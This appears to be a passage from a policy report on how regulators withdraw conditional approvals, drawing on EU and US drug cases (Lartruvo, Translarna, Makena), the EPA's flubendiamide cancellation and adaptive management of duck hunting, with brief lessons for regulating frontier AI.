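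It is harder to say how often the later evidence showed a benefit that patients would notice. Vokinger, Kesselheim and colleagues (2022), in *Therapeutic Value of Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval or Conditional Marketing Authorization*, found that 38% of conditionally approved uses were rated as having high added therapeutic value, with a lower share for cancer. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues found that only three of 18 drugs showed substantial benefit on a scale from the European Society for Medical Oncology. Those scores are based on the trials behind the first approval, so a low score may result from a weak trial rather than a weak drug.

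Survival data are more direct, but the best figures cover all cancer drugs approved from 2009 to 2013, not only those approved conditionally. According to *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence*, 44 uses of these drugs reached the market without evidence that they helped patients live longer. After a median of 5.4 years, studies had shown a survival gain for three of those uses.

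The ovarian cancer drug rucaparib shows how a surrogate endpoint can mislead. It received conditional approval in 2018 after tumours shrank in 55% of patients, but a later randomised trial found no overall survival advantage over chemotherapy. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the benefit of cancer drugs often remained limited even after conversion to standard approval. These studies all suggest that, at least in cancer, the required follow-up research benefited patients in a minority of cases, though none measures exactly how often.

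### Lartruvo: a failed trial and a quick exit

Lartruvo was a drug for advanced soft tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer of tissues such as muscle and fat. Doctors gave it with an older drug, doxorubicin. The European Medicines Agency's *Lartruvo* records that the EU authorised it on 9 November 2016, when the main study had included only a few patients. In return, the company, Eli Lilly, had to supply the results of a larger trial, ANNOUNCE.

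The ANNOUNCE trial compared doxorubicin plus Lartruvo with doxorubicin plus a placebo. Median survival was 20.4 months with Lartruvo and 19.8 months without it, and the full analysis found no advantage. The cancer also began to grow again sooner in patients who took Lartruvo, after 5.4 months instead of 6.8.

The agency saw preliminary results in January 2019 and immediately advised doctors not to start any new patients on the drug. On 26 April it recommended revoking the authorisation, and the Commission did so on 19 July, about six months after the bad result and 32 months after approval. It was the first time the EU had revoked a conditional authorisation.

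Several things made this easy. The survival trial reported two years after approval, so it was almost certainly well under way when the drug was approved, and Lilly did not have to recruit many patients who could get the drug elsewhere. The trial measured the outcome that mattered most and found no benefit, either overall or in the main subgroup. Patients could also still take doxorubicin.

The agency also dealt with new patients first, which stopped the number of users from growing while it examined the full data. OncLive's *EU panel recommends revoking olaratumab in soft tissue sarcoma* reported that Lilly planned an access programme so that people already taking Lartruvo could continue if they and their doctors wished.

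### Translarna: ten years of renewals

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease, mostly affecting boys, that gradually destroys the muscles and eventually kills by weakening the heart or breathing muscles. In some patients, a "nonsense" mutation makes cells stop too early when they build dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. The drug Translarna was supposed to help cells read past the mutation. It received conditional authorisation on 31 July 2014 (European Medicines Agency, *Translarna*), based on a phase II trial.

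The first confirmatory trial failed, but it suggested that patients whose walking was already getting worse might respond better than others. In November 2016 the committee concluded that the trial had not supplied the missing evidence. It kept the authorisation in place and required a second trial, aimed at those patients.

The European Medicines Agency's *EMA confirms recommendation for non-renewal of authorisation of Duchenne muscular dystrophy medicine* (2024) reports the results of the second trial, which enrolled 360 patients, 185 of them in the group that researchers expected to benefit most. After 72 weeks, the distance those 185 patients could walk in six minutes had fallen by 82 metres on Translarna and 90 metres on placebo. If the drug did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time.

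The company also had real-world data, in which patients in a registry of Translarna users lost the ability to walk about 3.5 years later than patients in an older registry who had not taken it. That would be a very large benefit if the drug had caused it, but researchers had followed the untreated patients from 2006 to 2016 and the treated ones from 2015 to 2022, by which time physiotherapy and other care had improved. The two groups also had different mixes of mutations, and the company's analysis ignored the long-term effect of steroids, the main existing treatment. The committee rightly trusted the two randomised trials more.

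The committee first recommended against renewal on 14 September 2023. The agency described what followed in an October 2024 announcement, also titled *Translarna*. The company appealed, and the committee confirmed its opinion in January 2024. In May the Commission sent the case back, asking whether the data were comprehensive enough to reach a conclusion and whether further real-world data might change it. After a Court of Justice ruling in another case, the agency also convened a new group of neurology experts. The committee recommended against renewal again in June and, after a second appeal, in October. The Commission ended the authorisation on 28 March 2025, 18 months after the first negative opinion.

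The Commission's question about comprehensive data exposes an awkward feature of the rules. An authorisation is conditional because the data are incomplete, so a company can defend it by arguing that they still are. It can make this argument when a trial fails overall but hints at a benefit in some subgroup. Testing one such hint was reasonable, especially for a disease with so few treatments, but the regulation does not require anyone to decide beforehand how many attempts a company gets. In this case the second attempt took almost seven years. Health systems that paid for the drug were spending more than €200,000 a year per patient, according to *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence*.

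### Why it is hard to take a drug away

Translarna's patients had much more to lose than Lartruvo's. Those in the registry had taken the drug for five and a half years on average and had hardly any alternatives. The parents of a boy who can still walk cannot see how he would have done without treatment. To them, stopping means risking their own child's health because of an average result in other patients. The committee had found only that the benefit was unconfirmed, which is weaker than finding that the drug does nothing, and there was no alarming side effect that would have decided the question.

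Parents spoke directly to the committee several times, and patient organisations and treating doctors sent in their views. The committee should hear from them, because they know what the disease is like and which abilities matter most. But their input gives the regulator a skewed picture of who is affected. Families who fear losing a drug know who they are and can organise, while most of the patients who would gain if a health service spent the same money on something else don't know that the decision affects them.

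Delay also favours existing users. When the Commission sent the case back in 2024, Duchenne UK's *Access to treatments* noted that all eligible patients would keep their access during the new evaluation. Even the final decision not to renew the authorisation did not stop treatment everywhere. *Update to the Duchenne Community* (2025), from the manufacturer PTC Therapeutics, told families that individual EU countries could still find ways to provide the drug. But Institut de Myologie's *DMD* (2025) reports that France stopped reimbursing it after a ministerial decision on 17 June 2025. In Britain, which now makes its own licensing decisions, the drug remained approved for use in the National Health Service, according to Duchenne UK's *European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna ataluren*.

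The same problem occurs with drugs for other diseases and outside Europe. *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval of regenerative medicine* gives the example of midodrine, a blood pressure drug that American regulators struggled to withdraw because patients, doctors and professional bodies appealed. It contrasts this with Japan's rules for regenerative medicines, such as cell therapies. Under those rules, a conditional approval lapses automatically unless the company wins a standard one within a set period.

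In the EU, a drug with a pending renewal stays on the market until the Commission acts. Under the Japanese rule, the drug is withdrawn unless the company shows that it should stay, so delay does not help the company. The rule would not make losing a drug any easier for families, and it could remove a good drug whose trial was merely slow. But it would prevent a long wait for a decision like the one in the Translarna case.

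*The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence* argued, while Translarna was still on sale, that conditional authorisations are barely reversible in practice. That claim now looks slightly too strong. Besides Lartruvo and Translarna, the myeloma drug belantamab mafodotin lost its authorisation in December 2023, a little over three years after approval, when the agency recommended against renewal. The EU can withdraw a drug, but how long it takes seems to depend heavily on how attached users are to the drug.

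### What patients gain from early approval

The agency defends the system by pointing to the time it saves. For the 11 products that had converted to standard approval by 2016, it calculated that patients could get an approved drug four years earlier on average, which may be longer than a person with advanced cancer has left to live. HIV patients for whom other drugs had failed got Prezista nearly two years before it qualified for standard approval, and later evidence supported the early decision.

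The four-year figure is probably too high, though. It is the average time from conditional approval to conversion, so it is accurate only if companies would have needed just as long without an early licence. Without one, they would have had a stronger reason to hurry and might have recruited patients faster.

After a medicine is approved, patients may also have to wait for payers to cover it. In Spain, public reimbursement of the cancer drugs that Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues studied came a median of 2.4 years after approval. *Time-to-access of conditional vs. standard marketing authorisations in Italy, Spain, and Germany* found that conditional approval did not consistently shorten the time to access, because delays in national reimbursement offset the time gained by earlier approval.

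The agency also said that if a drug works, patients benefit from it while a late study continues, so extending the deadline does them little harm. This was true of Prezista but not of Lartruvo, and during the extension nobody knows whether the drug works. The case for early approval is therefore much stronger when a decisive trial is already running, because the trial will resolve the uncertainty that patients accept by taking the drug early.

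### The COVID-19 vaccines: fast answers from mass use

The COVID-19 vaccines went through the same legal procedure but moved to standard authorisation far sooner. Comirnaty, the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, was conditionally authorised on 21 December 2020 (Roscoe 2022, citing the agency's website). The Commission converted Moderna's Spikevax to a standard authorisation on 3 October 2022 and Comirnaty a week later, according to Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *CHMP Recommends Standard Marketing Authorisation for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2022). Comirnaty had been conditional for less than 22 months, under half the average for the first decade's conversions.

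AstraZeneca's vaccine is a better test of the monitoring because it had a side effect too rare for trials to find. According to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine*, by 22 March 2021 the EU's drug safety database held 62 reports of clots in the veins that drain the brain and 24 of clots in the veins of the abdomen. Eighteen of the cases were fatal. About 25 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine.

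Taken at face value, that is about one reported case per 290,000 people. A trial that gave the vaccine to 30,000 people would have had about a one in ten chance of including at least one case.

On 7 April 2021, the European Medicines Agency's safety committee concluded that doctors should regard unusual clots with low blood platelets as a very rare side effect of the vaccine. The agency's announcement, *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), added that the benefits still outweighed the risks. A week later, the agency's *COVID-19 vaccine safety update VAXZEVRIA* (2021) put the frequency at less than one in 10,000. The evidence led to a change in the product information within weeks, and the vaccine stayed in use.

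Most of the cases came from spontaneous reports, sent through systems that European countries already ran for all medicines, so no special study was needed. Such reports can reveal a harm that nobody thought to look for, which planned confirmatory studies usually don't. But this harm was easier to detect because clots and low platelets are an unusual combination, and doctors noticed it soon after vaccination. A slight rise in heart attacks might have gone unnoticed for much longer, because doctors see them all the time.

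The clots were detected quickly partly because so many people received the vaccine. A limited first licence would have exposed fewer people to the risk of clots, but it would have delayed their detection. A regulator of frontier AI would face the same trade-off in deciding how quickly to widen access to a new model. The choice was relatively easy for the vaccines, because restricting their use would have left people unprotected against a virus far more dangerous than the side effect.

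## Withdrawing conditional approvals in the United States: Makena and flubendiamide

American regulators also approve some products before the makers have supplied all the evidence. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, and flubendiamide, an insecticide, both reached the market this way. In both cases, manufacturers fought to keep selling the product after the regulator moved to withdraw it. The FDA took two and a half years to remove Makena after proposing to do so. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, approved flubendiamide only after its manufacturers agreed to request cancellation if the agency concluded that the insecticide did too much harm. The EPA removed it six months after reaching that conclusion.

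### Accelerated approval

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, after years of pressure from HIV patients. It covers drugs for serious conditions that lack adequate treatments. Witten, the FDA official who ran the Makena hearing, explains the rules in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (2023). A company can rely on a surrogate endpoint or on an "intermediate clinical endpoint", an event that patients experience but that matters mainly because of what it leads to. Either must be reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, which the company must then verify in a confirmatory study.

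If the study fails to verify the benefit, the FDA may withdraw the drug, but the law does not require it to. Unlike conditional approvals in the EU, American ones do not need annual renewal, so a drug stays on sale until the FDA or the manufacturer withdraws it.

Under the rules that applied to Makena, the FDA's drug centre had to notify the company that it proposed to withdraw approval. The company then had 15 days to ask for a hearing and another 30 to submit its data, while the agency had no comparable deadline. An advisory committee of outside experts attended the hearing and voted, and the head of the FDA made the decision.

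### Makena's two trials

The evidence for Makena came from a trial of 463 women who had already had one premature baby. *Current Approaches to Risk Assessment and Prevention of Preterm Birth* reports that about 55% of the women on placebo gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 36% of those on the drug. That is a large effect, and the FDA approved Makena on 3 February 2011.

Premature birth was the intermediate endpoint. Parents and doctors ultimately want the baby to survive in good health, and the trial did not show that Makena helped with this. Some complications were less common in the treated group, but deaths and a combined measure of newborn illness did not fall. The researchers had not designed the trial to test those outcomes, so the FDA required a much larger trial, called PROLONG.

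PROLONG started enrolling women in 2009, before the approval, but did not finish until 2018. Once Makena had become standard care, American women at high risk had little reason to accept a one-in-three chance of a placebo. According to *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone*, only 22% of the participants came from the United States, while 61% came from Russia and Ukraine.

The trial eventually enrolled 1,708 women, nearly four times as many as the original trial, and found no benefit. About 11% of women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. Among the babies, 5.6% in the Makena group died or had one of the listed complications, compared with 5.0% in the placebo group. Neither difference was statistically significant.

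### Four years from result to withdrawal

The manufacturer, AMAG, announced the result in March 2019. That October, an FDA advisory committee voted nine to seven in favour of pursuing withdrawal, and the agency's drug centre proposed it on 5 October 2020. AMAG asked for a hearing nine days later. Covis Pharma then bought the company and continued to contest the withdrawal.

Covis accepted that PROLONG had not verified any benefit to babies, but argued that the trial had studied the wrong women. Its participants were at lower risk of premature birth than the women in the original trial, and differed from them in race, education, marital status and drug use. Few had a short cervix, which makes premature birth more likely. If Makena worked only in women at high risk, PROLONG might have missed the effect.

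This was a reasonable hypothesis, and the drug centre tested it. If the different mix of women explained the different results, some groups in the original trial should have responded better than others. The centre found no such pattern for race or for how early the previous baby was born. It also found no benefit in any of the subgroups that PROLONG's designers had chosen in advance, or in women with several risk factors.

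Covis offered a new analysis of the 294 women who had joined PROLONG before 20 weeks of pregnancy. The analysis measured the time from joining the trial to delivery, and Makena seemed to work better in women with a worse recent birth history. The drug centre replied that this measure counted a stillbirth the same as a live birth. It also applied the analysis to similar women in the original trial and did not find the pattern. Translarna's maker had also pointed to a promising subgroup after a failed trial, and got a second trial and several more years on the market.

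Makena's early approval had helped create this dispute, because it pushed recruitment abroad and let Covis argue that the participants differed from American patients. The objection was weak by the end, but it would have been harder to make if most of the women had come from the original population.

The hearing took place from 17 to 19 October 2022. Witten records that the committee voted 15 to 0 that PROLONG had not verified a benefit to babies, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the available evidence did not show that Makena was effective at preventing premature birth. Covis wanted to keep selling the drug while it ran another trial, but the committee rejected this by 14 votes to 1.

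Procedure took up most of the two and a half years between the proposal and the withdrawal. The FDA took ten months to grant the hearing. Preparations, which included arguments over documents, questions and the committee's membership, took another 14 months. The hearing lasted three days, and the decision followed almost six months later. In March 2023 Covis offered to withdraw the drug if it could wind down sales so that women already taking it could finish their treatment.

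The FDA refused to delay the withdrawal and ended its approval of Makena on 6 April, with immediate effect. The notice also ended the approval of eight generic versions (FDA, 2023). The drug had been on sale for 12 years, four of them after the failed trial became public. It could cause blood clots, depression and allergic reactions (Fortune, 2023), and the FDA's staff saw no reason to accept those risks without a confirmed benefit.

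### How many accelerated approvals turn out well?

Makena's maker was unusual in fighting withdrawal to the end. Other companies had withdrawn their products once the FDA made its intentions clear. Fortune described the Makena decision as the first time the agency had forced the removal of a drug approved on promising early data. In one similar case, in 2011, the FDA revoked Avastin's approval for breast cancer over the manufacturer's objections, but the drug stayed on sale for other cancers.

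*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) offers a reason why companies usually give way to the regulator. Drug companies earn more from their newest products than from older ones, and the same regulator will judge the products they develop next. A company with many drugs in development would therefore be foolish to fight the regulator too hard over one of its drugs. This incentive should be much weaker for a company that depends mainly on products already on the market.

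Confirmation fairly often fails or is inconclusive. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA from 2013 to 2017. By 2023, the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, ten were off the market and seven were still waiting. But confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life, which probably matter more to patients than regulatory status, for only 20 (43%). Many of the conversions relied on another surrogate endpoint, usually the time before the cancer grew again.

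Other post-approval studies have often been slow. *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (Moore and Furberg, 2014) examined the new drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 study commitments. Healio's *Expedited FDA reviews examined in new study* (2013) reports that the drugs with expedited reviews had been tested in fewer patients than those with standard reviews and still had unanswered safety questions.

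A more recent study found a much higher completion rate. Companies completed post-approval studies for nearly nine out of ten drugs that had such obligations, according to *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026). This may reflect real improvement, but the older figure is based on individual commitments at a fixed point, while the newer one is based on drugs. Both also include many studies unrelated to accelerated approval, such as further safety tests on drugs whose benefits were already clear.

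### The 2022 reform

Congress changed accelerated approval in a law enacted on 29 December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug by this route. By the date of approval, it must set the conditions for the trial, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report their progress every six months and face penalties if they do not pursue the trial with due diligence.

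The law also replaced the old hearing with a shorter procedure. A company facing withdrawal gets an explanation, can meet the head of the FDA or a deputy, and can appeal in writing. The public can comment. The company can ask for an advisory committee to consider the issue only if one has not already done so. The old rules still applied to Makena because its withdrawal was already in progress.

The argument for starting confirmatory trials earlier was good. The FDA's cancer specialists had found that failed drugs left the market after about four years if the confirmatory trial was running at approval, and after about seven if it was not. Companies that start trials early may also be better organised, which could explain part of the gap.

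The agency used the new power in March 2024, when it declined to approve two uses of odronextamab, a lymphoma drug from Regeneron. The company said the only obstacle was the enrolment status of its confirmatory trials. The reform was intended for cases like this, but patients with few other options had to wait for a drug that might help them.

At least one withdrawal has gone faster. The FDA first used the new procedure on the myeloma drug Pepaxto, which it proposed removing in July 2023 and removed in February 2024. But the company had stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in 2021, and the confirmatory trial had suggested that patients on it died sooner. A profitable drug with loyal users would be a harder test of the procedure. A law firm's article on JD Supra cited the length of the Makena dispute to argue that even companies without early trials would probably have an adequate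 chance to propose solutions before withdrawal.

Makena shows a limit of the reform. Its confirmatory trial was already under way at approval, yet took more than seven more years to finish. The trial needed to enroll most of its participants before the drug became standard care. The new law allows the FDA to ask for that, but does not require it. Congress also left the word "may" in the provision on withdrawal, so a failed trial still does not end an approval by itself.

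### Conditional registration of pesticides

A company needs a registration from the EPA to sell a pesticide in the United States. The EPA normally requires data on the product's effects on health and the environment before registering it, but can grant a conditional registration when some of the data are missing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the rules in *Pesticides* (2013).

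Most conditional registrations cover products similar to existing ones, or new uses of a product already on sale. The EPA can also conditionally register a new active ingredient, which is riskier, if it introduced a data requirement so recently that the company has not had time to meet it. Companies typically get one to four years to supply the data. The agency must also conclude that the pesticide will not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment" in the meantime. It decides what is unreasonable by weighing harms against economic and social benefits, so it can accept some damage to wildlife if the pesticide is useful enough.

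The EPA could not say how many of these registrations it had granted. Its database listed 11,205 of 16,156 active registrations as conditional, but staff could not update a product's status once the company had met the conditions. They had also used the term "conditional" for routine matters such as changes to warnings. The 20 product managers were each responsible for about 800 registrations, which they tracked with spreadsheets, handwritten notes and memory.

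The EPA took about a decade to notice some gaps in its evidence. It conditionally registered a product containing the weedkiller foramsulfuron in 2002 and required two studies of its effects on plants by December 2004. In 2012 the EPA discovered that it had received neither. It contacted the company, which did not intend to do them, and cancelled the registration in February 2013. The company registering acetamiprid, an insecticide from a group that beekeepers suspected of harming bees, submitted a honeybee study in 2001, before the EPA granted the registration. About ten years later, the EPA found that it had never reviewed the study.

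EPA officials defended the programme, saying their review of 544 conditional registrations had found that companies completed 96% of the required actions on time. The GAO could not verify this, partly because the EPA had lost some of the documents. In 2014 the EPA published a further analysis, which found that the vast majority of companies had submitted their data and that the agency had reviewed it. The typical company may well have complied, but officials could not recall any case in which the later data had led them to cancel a registration, so it is unclear whether the data had much influence on their decisions.

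When the GAO told the EPA about the tracking problem in 1986, the agency promised a new system. The GAO reports that by June 2024 the EPA had an automated system and had stopped using conditional registration for new active ingredients.

### Flubendiamide and the promise to cancel

The EPA conditionally registered flubendiamide, an insecticide that Bayer sold as Belt, in August 2008. Farmers could use it on more than 200 crops. It kills caterpillars and is much less dangerous to people than many older insecticides. The agency was worried about water, because flubendiamide breaks down slowly into another chemical, des-iodo, which is more toxic to the small invertebrates that live in the sediment of ponds and streams. Fish feed on these animals. If both chemicals accumulated year after year, they might eventually reach harmful levels even if a short study had found no harm.

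Bayer and its partner Nichino thought that strips of vegetation beside the fields would keep enough of the insecticide out of the water. The EPA let them sell it while they gathered evidence, on the unusual condition that they request cancellation within one week of being told that the agency had reviewed the data and decided continued use would cause unreasonable harm. The companies accepted this in writing.

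The evidence took longer than planned, and the EPA extended the registration while it argued with Bayer about what the data meant. Bayer relied on farm-pond measurements, which it said were lower than the EPA's models had predicted. The EPA thought the same measurements showed the chemicals building up. On 29 January 2016 the EPA announced its finding of unreasonable harm and asked the companies to honour the agreement.

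The companies refused, so the EPA began cancelling the registrations with a notice dated 4 March, on the ground that the companies had broken the terms. The companies asked for a hearing, where they wanted to argue about the science, but pesticide law limits such hearings to whether the company met the condition and what should happen to existing stocks. It also requires a decision within 75 days of the request. An administrative law judge ruled for the agency on 1 June, and the EPA's Environmental Appeals Board upheld the cancellation on 29 July.

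Bayer announced the same day that it would stop US sales but maintained that the product was safe. *Bayer says will halt future U.S. sales of insecticide* (Polansek, 2016) reported that the board had let farmers and retailers use up their existing supplies.

### Did the agreement make the difference?

| | Makena | Flubendiamide |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional approval | February 2011 | August 2008 |
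| Regulator moves to end it | October 2020 | January 2016 |
| Approval ends | April 2023 | July 2016 |
| Time on sale before the regulator's move | 9 years 8 months | 7 years 6 months |
| Time from that move to the end | 30 months | 6 months |

The agreement did not shorten the wait for a finding, which was the longest part of both cases. Flubendiamide was on sale for seven and a half years before the EPA made its finding. A promise to cancel after an unfavourable finding gives a company no reason to produce evidence quickly and, if anything, gives it a reason to prolong the dispute over the data.

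After the finding, the agreement made it easier for the EPA to cancel flubendiamide's registration. The agency only had to show that the companies had promised to request cancellation and had not done so, which nobody could seriously deny. Without the agreement, it would probably have had to prove in a full cancellation hearing that flubendiamide did unreasonable harm, with experts on each side arguing over pond measurements.

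Bayer's agreement with the EPA worked because the law provided for a narrow hearing with a deadline. Bayer broke its promise within days, and the promise alone would have left the EPA with little recourse. The FDA had no equivalent procedure for Makena. It could have written a similar term into the 2011 approval, but Covis might still have demanded a hearing and contested every issue.

The other drug cases also suggest that the agreement explains only part of the gap. Avastin went through the same kind of hearing as Makena, with no promise from its manufacturer, and the FDA finished in 11 months. Pepaxto took less than eight months under the new rules. Flubendiamide's six months is fast but not remarkable next to those cases. Makena was slow largely because the FDA took two years to get to a three-day hearing.

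Farmers who lost flubendiamide could also generally buy another insecticide, whereas women who had already lost a premature baby had no other approved drug to prevent another premature birth, and some of their doctors still believed Makena worked. Those circumstances make a regulator more cautious about withdrawing an approval, whatever its formal terms.

Even so, a term agreed in advance could have prevented much of the dispute over Makena. Suppose the 2011 approval had required the company to request withdrawal if PROLONG showed no benefit on either of its two main measures. Covis agreed in 2022 that the trial had not verified a benefit, so there would have been little left to decide. The company could still have asked to test the drug in women at higher risk, but it could not have sold the drug in the meantime.

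A trial result would also have been a fairer trigger than the one for flubendiamide, because both sides can check it. The flubendiamide agreement depended on the EPA's judgment that the harm was unreasonable, and the companies could not challenge that judgment at the hearing. Bayer had a point when it complained that nobody independent had examined the science, even though it had accepted the condition and sold the product under it for years. Anyone drafting withdrawal powers for AI faces the same choice between a measurable result and a regulator's judgment. A measurable result is harder to dispute, but the regulator has to know beforehand what to measure.

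Existing stocks are a separate problem. Once the FDA had withdrawn Makena, companies could no longer lawfully ship it between states. The EPA's decision stopped Bayer's sales of flubendiamide, but farmers continued to spray what was already in the supply chain. Des-iodo, the chemical whose slow build-up had worried the agency, also remained in the ponds.

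## Setting duck-hunting limits by testing rival models

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, which sets national limits on duck hunting, collects its own evidence, with help from Canada and the states. Since 1995 it has chosen each season's rules through adaptive harvest management, which tests rival models of the duck population against a yearly count. This is probably the strongest example of managers learning from their own decisions. Yet they needed decades to partly answer their main question, and at one point they put 97% of their confidence in a model they later all but abandoned.

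### Two disagreements about mallards

The programme began with mallards, which make up a large part of the American duck harvest and are usually a good guide to how other species are doing. Biologists disagreed about whether hunting deaths add to natural deaths or replace them. Suppose 30 of every 100 mallards would die in a year without hunting, and hunters shoot 10. If hunting deaths are "additive", 30% of the remaining 90 birds also die, for a total of 37. If they are "compensatory", fewer of the remaining birds die naturally, perhaps because they have less competition for food, and the total stays at 30.

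Biologists also disagreed about how strongly crowding reduces mallard reproduction, an effect ecologists call density dependence. If the effect is strong, each female raises many more young when the population is small, so the population recovers from heavy shooting faster than it would if the effect were weak.

Combining the two views on each question gave the Service four models. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* for the 2002 season worked out the best policy under each. If hunting deaths are compensatory, the Service should allow the most generous season every year, whatever the count, because hunting at that level does not affect the population. If they are additive and reproduction responds weakly to crowding, the Service should be much more careful.

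### From the spring count to the hunting season

Every spring, survey crews fly over the breeding grounds and count mallards and ponds. They count ponds because ducks breed better in wet years. Before the hunting season, biologists put numbered bands on some of the birds. Hunters report the bands they find, which lets the Service estimate the share of mallards shot.

The Service compares the count with each model's prediction and updates the models' weights, which express its confidence in each. It then calculates which season would give hunters the largest total harvest over the long term for each combination of mallard and pond numbers it might find. Ducks left alive to breed count in the calculation because a collapsed population provides no future harvest.

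The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service chooses from a fixed menu of seasons. The table shows the menu for the Mississippi Flyway, one of the four migration routes the Service uses to set rules, as given in its *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024). The last column shows the mallard count that leads to each season when there are 5 million ponds and the previous season was liberal. The decision table lists mallard counts in steps of 250,000.

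| Season | Days | Daily limit per hunter | Expected harvest of adult males | Mallard count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0 | None | 0.9%, in Canada | 4 million or fewer |
| Restrictive | 30 | 3 ducks, including 2 mallards | 5.5% | 4.25 to 4.75 million |
| Moderate | 45 | 6 ducks, including 4 mallards | 9.4% | 5 million |
| Liberal | 60 | 6 ducks, including 4 mallards | 11.1% | 5.25 million or more |

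The moderate and liberal seasons differ in length, and a hunter may shoot one female mallard under moderate rules but two under liberal ones. In 2024 the survey found 6.61 million mallards in the middle of the continent and 5.16 million ponds, so the Service's calculation favoured a liberal season for 2025.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service used to set each autumn's rules after that year's spring count. It now sets them a year ahead, so the counts in its *Waterfowl Population Status Report 2026* (2026) will inform the 2027–28 season. The Service's simulations suggested that the delay would make little difference to the results.

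### How one count changes the weights

The Service updates the weights using Bayes' theorem. It multiplies each model's old weight by the probability the model gave to the actual count, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose four models, each with a starting weight of 0.25, predict 7, 8, 9 and 10 million mallards. Each prediction has a standard deviation of 1 million, and the survey counts 8 million. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability of the count under each model is proportional to exp(−d²/2), where d is the difference between the prediction and the count in millions. The four values are 0.61, 1, 0.61 and 0.14. Dividing each by their sum, 2.35, gives new weights of about 0.26, 0.43, 0.26 and 0.06.

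The model that predicted the count exactly still has less than half the weight, and the weights of the two that missed by a million have not fallen. The Service would use the new weights to set the next season's hunting limits, and update the weights again after the next count.

The result depends heavily on the standard deviation. If it were 2 million instead of 1 million, the same count would give weights of about 0.26, 0.30, 0.26 and 0.18, and even the worst model would still be plausible. Managers who understate the uncertainty in their predictions will therefore become confident too quickly.

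### The model that won for the wrong reason

The Service made this mistake in its first years. After one update, in 1996, the two compensatory models had almost no weight left. By 2001, the model that combined additive deaths with a strong response to crowding had 97% of the weight, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2001). The same report warned that leaving out sources of uncertainty could make the weights change unrealistically fast.

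A year later, the Service announced that its updating procedure had indeed left out some random errors. It had also found that its calculations predicted populations 11% too large on average, because its estimates of survival or reproduction were too high. The leading model had performed best because it predicted the slowest growth, which partly cancelled this bias, so its success was poor evidence for its biological assumptions.

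The Service corrected both problems, revised the models, and recalculated the weights from 1995 onwards. This table shows the total weight of the models on each side of the two disagreements.

| Count used | Method | Hunting deaths are additive | Weak response to crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start, 1995) | Both | 50% | 50% |
| 2001 | Original | Over 99% | 3% |
| 2001 | Corrected | 54% | 86% |
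| 2002 | Corrected | 55% | 87% |
| 2019 | Corrected | 72% | Over 99% |

The correction reversed the conclusion about crowding and almost erased the one about hunting. It is the best evidence that the Service could learn from the programme, because the Service discovered that its method was producing false confidence and published the correction. It could find the problem because it had kept its old counts and could test the new models against them.

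The corrected models' predictions for 1996 to 2002 still differed from the counts by as much as 25%. The Service reported an average difference of 6%, but overestimates and underestimates offset each other in that average. The average size of the errors, regardless of direction, was about 8%.

### Why the main question took so long

That worst error was for 1999, when the survey found 10.8 million mallards in its main area and the corrected models together predicted 8.1 million. All four models predicted too few, and the two with a strong response to crowding did worst. Their combined weight fell from 45% to 15% in one year.

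Much of the early evidence on crowding therefore came from a year in which none of the models did well. In 2021 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service suggested that all four might be missing an important factor. Updating the weights only compares the models with one another, so a model can gain a lot of weight by being less wrong than the others.

Evidence about hunting deaths accumulated very slowly. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service called it "equivocal" in 2003, when additive deaths had 58% of the weight, and again in 2007, when they had 60%. After the 2019 count they had 72%, or odds of about five to two after 24 years. Mallards had changed little since 1995, so a late answer was still useful.

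One likely reason for the delay is that hunting pressure barely changed. To find out how hunting affects survival, managers need to compare years of heavy and light hunting. Between 1995 and 2001 the estimated harvest rate stayed between 10% and 13%, and the liberal seasons continued afterwards. The Service learns passively, by choosing the season it expects to be best and seeing what happens. It could have learned faster by alternating strict and liberal seasons, but hunters would have lost hunting days.

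The lack of a proper experiment also limits what the Service can learn about its own rules. In 2002 it let moderate and liberal seasons open about a week earlier and close about a week later, and expected this to raise the mallard harvest rate by about 15%. By 2024 the Service had reduced its estimate to about 4%, with enough uncertainty that the true effect could be zero. It cautioned that a reliable answer would require controls and random assignment.

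In 2022 the Service replaced the four mallard models with a single model. It estimates how far hunting reduces survival, and can allow for fewer natural deaths offsetting part of the loss. This is better than choosing between additive and compensatory deaths, since the truth may well lie between the two. The Service updates the estimate each year from counts, recovered bands and the ratio of young to adult birds in the harvest. In 2024 the estimated effect was clearly above zero for both males and females, so hunting seems to reduce survival.

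### Did learning change the seasons?

The season for mid-continent mallards hardly changed. The 2001 and 2002 reports both recommended liberal rules, although the Service had overturned its conclusions about the biology in between. In 2024 it still had no experience with its current moderate or restrictive rules. A waterfowl coordinator at the Arkansas Game and Fish Commission said liberal seasons had been in place since 1995, through high and low counts.

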